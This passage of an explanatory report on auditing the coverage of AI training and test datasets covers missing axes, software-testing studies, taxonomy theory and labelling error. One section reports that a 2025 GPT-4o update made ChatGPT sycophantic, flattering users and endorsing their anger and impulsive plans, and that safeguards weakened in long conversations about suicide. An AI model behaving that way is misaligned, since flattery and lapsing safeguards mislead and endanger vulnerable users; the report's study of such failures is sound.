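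Recording how the text was produced also changed how the other counts should be read. Hausa and Swahili each have five slices that consist mainly of native material, and French has three, but the native material in the two African languages does not cover more types of harm. When Onuoha and colleagues broke the native material down by six types of harm, it covered four types in French, four in Swahili and two in Hausa. Neither African language had native material on self-harm, and Hausa had no translated material on it either.

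Script was the clearest constant axis, with every slice in the Latin alphabet. This is expected for French, but people also write Hausa in Ajami, a script derived from Arabic, and none of the seven Hausa slices includes it. The researchers could see the gap because they knew from other literature that Ajami is in use.

To fill the gap, someone would have to collect Hausa text in Ajami. The audit doesn't show how much this would improve a model, or how many Hausa speakers would write to a chatbot in Ajami. An auditor would want to know how many speakers would use it before paying to collect the text.

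Onuoha and colleagues also recorded each dataset's own labels before translating them into the six common types, because the datasets classified harm in at least ten incompatible ways. When a label fitted none of the six, they marked it as outside the framework. One Swahili resource on fraud and leaks of private information fell entirely outside. Forcing it into the nearest type would have hidden two kinds of harm missing from their list.

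Only one person assessed each slice in the audit, and the team didn't measure how often a second person would have agreed. They found the datasets by following citations and searching, so they probably missed some. Fields that apply to a whole slice can also hide variation inside it. For instance, the Swahili resource on fraud contains some tasks written in Kenya and more that were translated, and the researchers had to count the whole resource as translated.

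### Failures after release

Developers sometimes discover an axis only when a released model fails. OpenAI described two such cases in 2025.

On 25 April of that year, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said its pre-release tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

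The missing axis was the assistant's stance towards the user. Sorting test questions more finely by subject wouldn't have helped, because a model can flatter people on any subject. User ratings weren't a reliable substitute either, since people may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release.

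The other case concerned conversation length. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation got longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal thoughts, but after many more messages give an answer that broke its rules. A test that contained only opening messages would have missed this. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards for long conversations and studying how to keep them reliable across multiple conversations. Earlier conversations are another possible axis, because counting the turns in the current conversation doesn't capture what the user said in previous ones.

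Both posts are the company's own accounts and give little detail about the training data. They are good evidence that the tests lacked an axis, but weaker evidence that the training data lacked one.

When a deployed model fails, an auditor can find the most similar test item that the model passed and list every difference between the two cases. If both have the same tags, each difference is a candidate for the missing axis. This works even with one failure, although the auditor can't tell from one failure which difference caused it. The drawback is that the method can't be used until someone has received a bad answer.

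### What software testers overlook

Software testers also have to list the ways in which cases can differ, and researchers have measured how often testers leave something out. Testers' terms conflict with this report's, since they call an axis a "category" and a value on it a "choice", so this section uses "axis" and "value" instead.

A program reads two numbers, m and n, from a file and calculates 1/(m + n). One axis for testing it is the state of the file, which may be absent, empty or filled. Another is whether m + n equals zero. A tester who lists only the state of the file may never try numbers that add up to zero, and so may never find out how the program handles division by zero.

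In *On the Identification of Categories and Choices for Specification-Based Test Case Generation*, Chen, Poon and colleagues (2004) gave students written descriptions of three business systems and asked them to list the axes and values. The systems dealt with a wholesaler's credit sales, purchases by credit card, and meals for airline passengers. Forty-eight students in Melbourne worked on both of the first two, and 44 students at another university worked on the third. All had a lecture and a tutorial, then about three weeks to do the task.

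| System | Lists | Lists missing an axis | Lists missing a value | Missing axes per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit sales | 48 | 1 (2.1%) | 3 (6.3%) | 0.02 |
| Credit card purchases | 48 | 23 (47.9%) | 8 (16.7%) | 0.69 |
| Airline meals | 44 | 44 (100%) | 7 (15.9%) | 3.59 |

In the simplest system, students missed values slightly more often than axes. In the most complex system, every student missed at least one axis, while about one in six missed a value on an axis they had found.

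Part of this contrast arises because Chen and colleagues looked for missing values only on the axes a student listed. For example, some students listed "current" and "future" flight schedules but forgot "outdated" ones, which counts as a missing value. A student who left out the type of schedule altogether would have missed all three values, but the table would show one missing axis and no missing values.

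Chen and colleagues also warn against comparing the different groups of students. Unlike the others, the airline group had to divide the system into parts before starting, and 20% of the axes they proposed belonged to a different part. Comparing the first two systems is safer because the same students worked on both. Between those two, the share of lists with a missing axis rose from 2% to 48%.

Overly broad values were more common than missing ones in those two systems, affecting 71% and 65% of lists. An auditor checking for missing topics should probably also look for topics that need splitting, such as "medicine".

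### Whether experience and a checklist help

Poon, Tse and colleagues (2010), in *Contributions of tester experience and a checklist guideline*, repeated the exercise with 16 professionals with 8 to 20 years of experience developing and testing software. Eight worked on credit sales and card purchases, and the other eight on airline meals. The researchers then discussed everyone's mistakes with them, handed out a checklist, and had the two groups swap systems.

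The table shows the average number of axes that each person missed:

| System | Students | Professionals, first round | Professionals, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit sales | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Credit card purchases | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Airline meals | 3.59 | 1.38 | 0.50 |

The professionals missed an average of 0.88 axes each across the three systems, compared with 1.43 for the students. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the airline system. The professionals did worse on credit sales, where the eight of them missed five axes in total and the 48 students missed one. With only eight professionals, a few careless lists could explain this, but their experience didn't prevent omissions on an easy task.

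With the checklist, the total number of missing axes fell from 21 to seven. That is a large improvement, but it isn't clear how much of it the checklist caused. The professionals had also practiced and heard about their earlier mistakes, and no group did a second round without the checklist. One of the researchers marked the lists, knowing what result the team hoped for. Poon and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

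The wording of the checklist is another reason for caution. It includes a definite procedure for finding missing values, which is to check whether the listed values together cover every possible input. For missing axes, the tester is only asked to check whether any factor that affects the system has no axis, which is a useful reminder but gives no guidance on where to look.

Some of this should carry over to people who audit data, since they do the same kind of work. A chatbot's conversations vary in more ways than airline meals, so auditors working from memory will probably miss axes too. The testers had a written description that mentioned most of what mattered. Auditors may do worse, because nobody has a complete description of what people will ask a chatbot.

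The exact rates don't carry over, though. A tester's axis counts only if it changes what the program does, and the researchers could check this against the description. An auditor often can't tell whether an axis matters without training a model. Auditors can also read other people's schemes and work in teams, which these testers couldn't do.

Working in teams should help if members list axes separately. If each of three auditors had a 50% chance of missing an axis, independently of the others, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. In practice they would all miss it more often, because an axis that is hard for one person to notice is usually hard for the others. Poon and colleagues recommend mixing experienced and inexperienced testers, since neither group was better at everything. For alignment data, that could mean asking both someone who answers customers' questions and someone who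 trains models.

### An order for the checks

The quickest checks should come first, since they may find an axis before anyone has to collect data or train a model. The times here are rough guesses for one dataset.

1. **Make separate lists (an hour).** Two or three people each write down how conversations with the same tags could still differ. They should do this before looking at any other scheme, so that they don't all copy the same ideas. They then use a checklist that asks about who wrote and checked the text, what the user wanted, what the assistant could do, and what happened earlier.
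2. **Compare schemes (half a day).** The auditor sets the dataset's fields beside a documentation template and a scheme from another field, and notes what only one of them records.
3. **Read usage studies (a day).** The auditor looks for fields that the dataset lacks, choosing studies of products similar to the intended one.
4. **Review failures (a few days).** The auditor pairs each failure with a similar test that the model passed, and lists the differences.
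5. **Read real conversations (a week, plus permission).** A random sample of 300 will usually include any value that occurs in at least 1% of conversations. Privacy rules may make this step slow or impossible.
6. **Train models on matched datasets (weeks).** This is the teaching-control design, and it is worth the cost only for an axis that would be expensive to fix.

When a check suggests an axis, the auditor can first label 300 random items from the dataset. If the values vary, the next step is to label the rest. If all 300 items have the same value, other values probably make up less than 1% of the dataset, and the auditor needs to find out how common those values are in real use.

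## How many axes an audit should record

An auditor who works through those checks could easily end up with a dozen candidate axes. Recording all of them is rarely sensible, because each one takes time to label and divides the dataset into smaller cells. No list of axes can be complete until someone decides which differences matter.

### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved what he called the "theorem of the ugly duckling". If similarity means the number of shared properties, an ugly duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as one swan resembles another.

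The simplest version counts the groupings of n objects, where a grouping is any collection of them, including the empty collection and the collection of everything. Each object is either in a grouping or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ groupings. If a grouping contains two particular objects, each of the other n − 2 can still be in or out, so every pair of objects shares the same number of groupings, 2ⁿ⁻².

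Here are four conversations:

- A is about law and has one turn.
- B is about law and has several turns.
- C is about cookery and has one turn.
- D is about cookery and has several turns.

With n = 4 there are 16 groupings, and any two conversations share four of them. A and B have the same topic, while A and D seem to have nothing in common, but the counts are equal:

| Groupings that contain A and B | Groupings that contain A and D |
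|---|---|
| A, B (law) | A, D (law in one turn, or cookery in several) |
| A, B, C (law, or one turn) | A, B, D (law, or several turns) |
| A, B, D (law, or several turns) | A, C, D (cookery, or one turn) |
| All four | All four |

"Law in one turn, or cookery in several" is a peculiar category, but it is as easy to define as "law". In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) compared his ugly duckling theorem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise.

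No scheme could record every possible axis, because their number grows very quickly with the size of the dataset. An axis with two values divides a dataset in two, and there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to divide 300 items in two, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A useful scheme has to ignore most differences between items. Giving every item a serial number would make a scheme trivially complete, because the number determines everything else about the item, so the conditional entropy of any other axis is zero. But every cell would then contain one item, and the auditor would learn nothing from the counts.

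### Which groupings count

One reply is that "law" is a real property and "law in one turn, or cookery in several" is not, but Blumson shows in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that this distinction is hard to turn into a rule. The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, rejected "or" properties but accepted "and" properties, as long as something has both parts.

Suppose "law" and "one turn" are both real properties. Conversation A has both, so "law in one turn" is real too. But being about law is the same as being "about law, or about law in one turn", since the second half adds nothing. "Law" is therefore an "or" property, which Armstrong's rule forbids unless "law" and "law in one turn" are the same property. The same reasoning applies to "one turn", so all three would have to be the same property. Each conversation would then have only one property, and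 any two different conversations would share none, so every pair would again be equally similar.

Blumson's own solution keeps all the properties but gives them different weights. Philosophers disagree about whether the weights should reflect how important a property is to someone or how natural it is in itself. Either way, the weights break the tie. If "law", "cookery", "one turn" and "several turns" each have a weight of 1 and every other property has 0, then A shares a total weight of 1 with B, 1 with C and 0 with D.

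A tagging scheme in effect assigns a weight to each axis. A scheme that records only topic gives length a weight of zero, so A and C have nothing in common under it. Quine (1969) made a similar point that anyone who defines similarity by shared properties must still decide what counts as a property.

### Choosing axes for a purpose

Goodman (1972) argues in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that a claim of similarity means little until someone states the respect in which things are similar. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice shape and colour, while the pilot cares more about weight and the passenger about destination. Two suitcases of equal weight can therefore be alike for the pilot even if the passenger considers them different because they are going to different places.

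An axis can be accurate without being useful. Montgomery (2025), in *Issue Tracking Ecosystems*, imagines classifying sorting algorithms for a lecturer. Grouping them by speed would be useful, but grouping them by the number of letters in their names would not. Eckert and Kautz (2026), in *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops*, argue that people should judge a taxonomy by whether it suits its purpose, not by whether it is right or wrong.

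Choosing axes is still only partly a matter of taste, because many purposes are widely shared. Nearly everyone who trains a general assistant wants it to answer correctly, refuse dangerous requests and remember what the user said. Once an auditor has chosen those outcomes, whether an axis predicts them is a question of fact. Conversation length seems to affect both how well models answer and how reliably their safeguards work, while the number of letters in a message presumably affects neither except through the message's length.

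Nickerson and colleagues discuss a proposal that a good classification should let people infer an object's unobserved properties. They consider this desirable for some taxonomies but not essential. It is nearly essential for a coverage audit, because auditors count long conversations to predict how a model trained on them will behave. An axis that predicts many outcomes is also the safest choice for a public dataset, whose makers can't know what every later user will want.

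### When to stop adding axes

Nickerson and colleagues build a taxonomy in rounds. In each round, the researcher either examines more objects or thinks of new dimensions and tests them on objects. The researcher then checks a list of stopping rules. Eight are objective (besides the requirement that the result fit their definition of a taxonomy), and five are subjective, such as whether the taxonomy is concise. Two of the objective rules cause problems for an audit.

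One rule is to stop when the last round added no new dimensions or characteristics (axes or categories, in this report's terms). Whether a round meets this rule depends on what the researcher looked at in it. In their worked example, Nickerson and colleagues classified 15 kinds of mobile phone application and stopped after six rounds, with seven dimensions, because the last three applications needed nothing new. Three applications are weak evidence that no dimension is missing. Even if 30% of all applications would have prompted a new dimension, three chosen at random would include none of them about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

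Looking at more objects probably would not reveal a missing dimension either. Nickerson and colleagues examined mobile navigation and purchases of location-based content in the second round, but they added a dimension for the user's location only in the fifth, when they stopped to think about what might be missing. Three of the seven dimensions came from reflection like this. The navigation application had fitted the earlier dimensions, just as a six-turn conversation about law fits a list of topics.

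Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to an even smaller sample in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*. They classified nine protocols, which are sets of rules that AI agents use to exchange messages with each other or with tools. They had examined all nine by the third of five rounds, and the final round produced no new valid dimension. They chose only open-source protocols, so comparing them could not show how proprietary ones differ.

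The other troublesome rule requires every characteristic to have at least one object. Nickerson and colleagues call a characteristic without one "null", and the researcher must find an object for it or delete it. In a coverage audit, the null characteristics are often the main result. Applying the rule to the dataset of 1,000 single-turn conversations would delete "two to five turns" and "six or more turns", and the length axis would disappear with them.

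Their method also excludes any characteristic that all or nearly all the objects share, since it doesn't help to tell them apart. Partly for this reason, Sander and colleagues rejected a dimension that recorded which side can start an exchange. That makes sense for someone choosing between nine protocols, but an auditor of training data should want to know when nearly all the data has the same value on an axis.

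Nickerson and colleagues wanted to describe a set of objects rather than to find out what it lacked, but their method does keep empty combinations, which they call "voids". They noticed that no application in their table let members of a private group report information to each other without a payment, and suggested one for older people to share news of their health with friends. They also allow researchers to choose among the eight stopping rules. Eckert and Kautz, who classify the mistakes students make when reading computer code, adopted six, and the rule about null characteristics was one of the two they left out.

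An auditor can keep both rules by applying them to the target population instead of the dataset. A value then stays on the list if at least one real conversation has it, even if the dataset has none. Likewise, "no new axes" should mean that someone read a fresh sample of real conversations, looking for differences the tags miss, and found no new axes. Even then, the rule is only a guide. Montgomery used all eight objective rules and still warns that no objective test can show for certain that such a process is finished.

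### What each axis costs in cells

Nickerson and colleagues suggest seven dimensions, plus or minus two, as a possible limit on what people can comfortably use. For an audit, the number of items is usually a tighter limit. Suppose an auditor has 100,000 items and adds one axis at a time:

| Axis added | Values | Cells | Average items per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 50 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Length | 3 | 150 | 667 |
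| Intent | 6 | 900 | 111 |
| Persona | 5 | 4,500 | 22 |
| Tool use | 2 | 9,000 | 11 |
| Modality | 3 | 27,000 | 3.7 |
| Stance | 3 | 81,000 | 1.2 |

With all seven axes, an empty cell is no longer good evidence of a real gap. If items fell into cells at random, with every cell equally likely, about e^(−1.23), or 29%, of the cells would be empty, which is more than 23,000. Real conversations are far less evenly spread, so the actual number would be higher. To average 100 items per cell, the auditor would need 8.1 million items.

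Many of these cells also describe conversations that hardly anyone has, so an auditor who tried to fill all 81,000 would spend most of the budget on rare conversations.

### Covering pairs instead of cells

Software testers have the same problem, since they can't try every combination of a program's settings. A common solution is pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from different axes to appear together at least once. For example, a dataset would need a conversation about law with six or more turns, one about law with an image, and one with an image and six or more turns, but these can be three different conversations.

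The seven axes have 1,296 such pairs. One item covers 21 of them, because seven axes can be paired in 21 ways. The two largest axes, topic and intent, have 50 × 6 = 300 combinations, and each item has only one of them, so pairwise coverage needs at least 300 items. Here 300 is also enough, because the auditor can choose six items for each topic, one for each intent, and vary the other values among them.

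That is a huge saving on 81,000, but pairwise coverage misses a lot:

- **Combinations of three or more.** The dataset could satisfy the rule without a single long conversation about law that includes an image. There are 1,500 combinations of topic, intent and persona alone, and 300 items can cover at most a fifth of them.
- **Quantity.** One test run can be enough to expose a fault in a program. One training example is rarely enough to teach a model anything, so a pair that occurs once in 100,000 items is still close to a gap.
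- **Unrecorded axes.** A set of 300 items can cover every recorded pair and still be entirely in English.

Pairwise coverage is therefore more useful for designing a test set than for declaring a training set complete. For training data, an auditor can look at the 21 two-axis tables. The largest has 300 cells and would average 333 items per cell, enough that an empty cell would suggest a real gap. The auditor can then check specific three-way combinations where there is reason to expect problems.

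### Labelling errors add up

Software can compute length reliably, and often tool use and modality. A person or a model usually has to judge topic, intent, persona and stance. If a model labels each of these four correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, all four labels will be right for 0.9⁴, or 66%, of items. About 34,000 of the 100,000 items would be put in the wrong cell. Errors probably cluster in confusing conversations, which would reduce the number of misplaced items but make the counts for those conversations less accurate.

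Recent results suggest that 90% is optimistic for some axes. In the 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier, nearly a quarter of one model's intent labels were wrong. Kappa was a little above 0.5 for technical correctness and for Asking, Doing and Expressing, which is low for an audit that depends on small counts.

Labelling errors distort the counts of rare values most. Suppose users dispute the assistant's answer in 500 of 100,000 conversations (0.5%). A labelling model finds 80% of these (400) and wrongly tags 2% of the other 99,500 (1,990). The auditor sees 2,390 conversations tagged as disputes, but only 17% of the tags are correct.

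An auditor who knows the model's error rates can correct the total:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Here that is (0.0239 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 0.5%, the true share. But if the auditor believed the false-positive rate was 1.5% instead of 2%, the answer would be 1.1%, more than twice the true share. A hand check of 300 ordinary conversations would turn up about six false positives, too few to tell 1.5% from 2%. For a rare value, the auditor does better to read a sample of the tagged items and count how many are tagged correctly.

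### A decision rule

An auditor can put four questions to each candidate axis. The thresholds are suggestions, and a strict safety audit would need different ones.

1. **Is it likely to affect an outcome that matters?** Good evidence would be an experiment with matched datasets, a pattern within cells that holds up in fresh data, or a documented failure. A plausible guess justifies a small trial but not the labelling of a whole dataset.
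2. **Does it vary in the target population?** At least 1% of real conversations should differ from the commonest value, or fewer if mistakes there would be dangerous. The recorded tags shouldn't already predict the axis, which the auditor can check with conditional entropy.
3. **Can anyone label it reliably?** Either software can compute it, or two labellers reach a kappa of at least 0.6 on a few hundred items. For a rare value, most of the tagged items should turn out to be real.
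4. **Is it worth the cost?** The cost includes labelling, checking the labels and having fewer items in each cell.

If an axis fails either of the first two tests, the auditor should leave it out. If it fails only the third, metadata or a clearer definition may make it usable. An axis that matters but never varies in the dataset doesn't need a column of tags, because one sentence in the documentation can record its value for every item.

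Conversation length is clearly worth recording for a dataset of 100,000 items that has only topic tags and will train a general assistant. Models answer worse when information arrives over several turns, and many real conversations go beyond one exchange. Once the auditor has defined a turn, software can count turns in minutes without errors. Dividing length into three values leaves an average of 667 items for each combination of topic and length, which is plenty. These reasons don't establish how many long conversations the dataset needs.

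The user's age group fails for the same dataset. None of the training experiments described earlier isolates the effect of the user's age, although users of a general assistant certainly vary in age and a good explanation for a child may differ from one for an adult. Most people don't state their age, so a labeller would have to guess from spelling or subject matter. If 5% of users did state it and the auditor used five age groups, the 5,000 usable items would be spread over 250 combinations of topic and age, an average of 20 each, and the other 95,000 would be labelled "not stated".

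The result could be different for another product. A company that makes a homework tutor for children might have each pupil's school year in its account records and would have a much stronger reason to expect age to matter, so the age axis would probably pass.

### Listing the axes that an audit leaves out

An auditor who rejects an axis should say so in the dataset's documentation. Otherwise a later user can't tell whether the auditor considered it and decided against it, or never thought of it. Three pieces of information are enough for each axis, as in these invented entries:

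| Unrecorded axis | Values in the dataset | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| User's age group | Unknown | Few users state it, and guesses would be unreliable |
| Input modality | Constant: all text | This entry covers every item |
| Regional variety of English | Varies in a sample of 300 | Two labellers agreed too rarely (kappa 0.35) |

The middle column matters most to someone deciding whether to reuse the data. The makers of an assistant that reads photos would see that they need more data, and the makers of a product for Scottish users would see that they could label the existing items if they found a better method.

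Sander and colleagues set a good example in their work on protocols. They describe three dimensions they rejected, the values they considered for each, and their reasons for rejecting them. One was simplicity, which they found too vague to divide into clear categories. Another was which side can start an exchange. A reader who needs that dimension can find it in their description and add it back.

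Such a list can include only axes that somebody has thought of. The auditor should therefore also state which checks produced it, such as comparing schemes or reading 300 real conversations, so that later users know what has not been checked.
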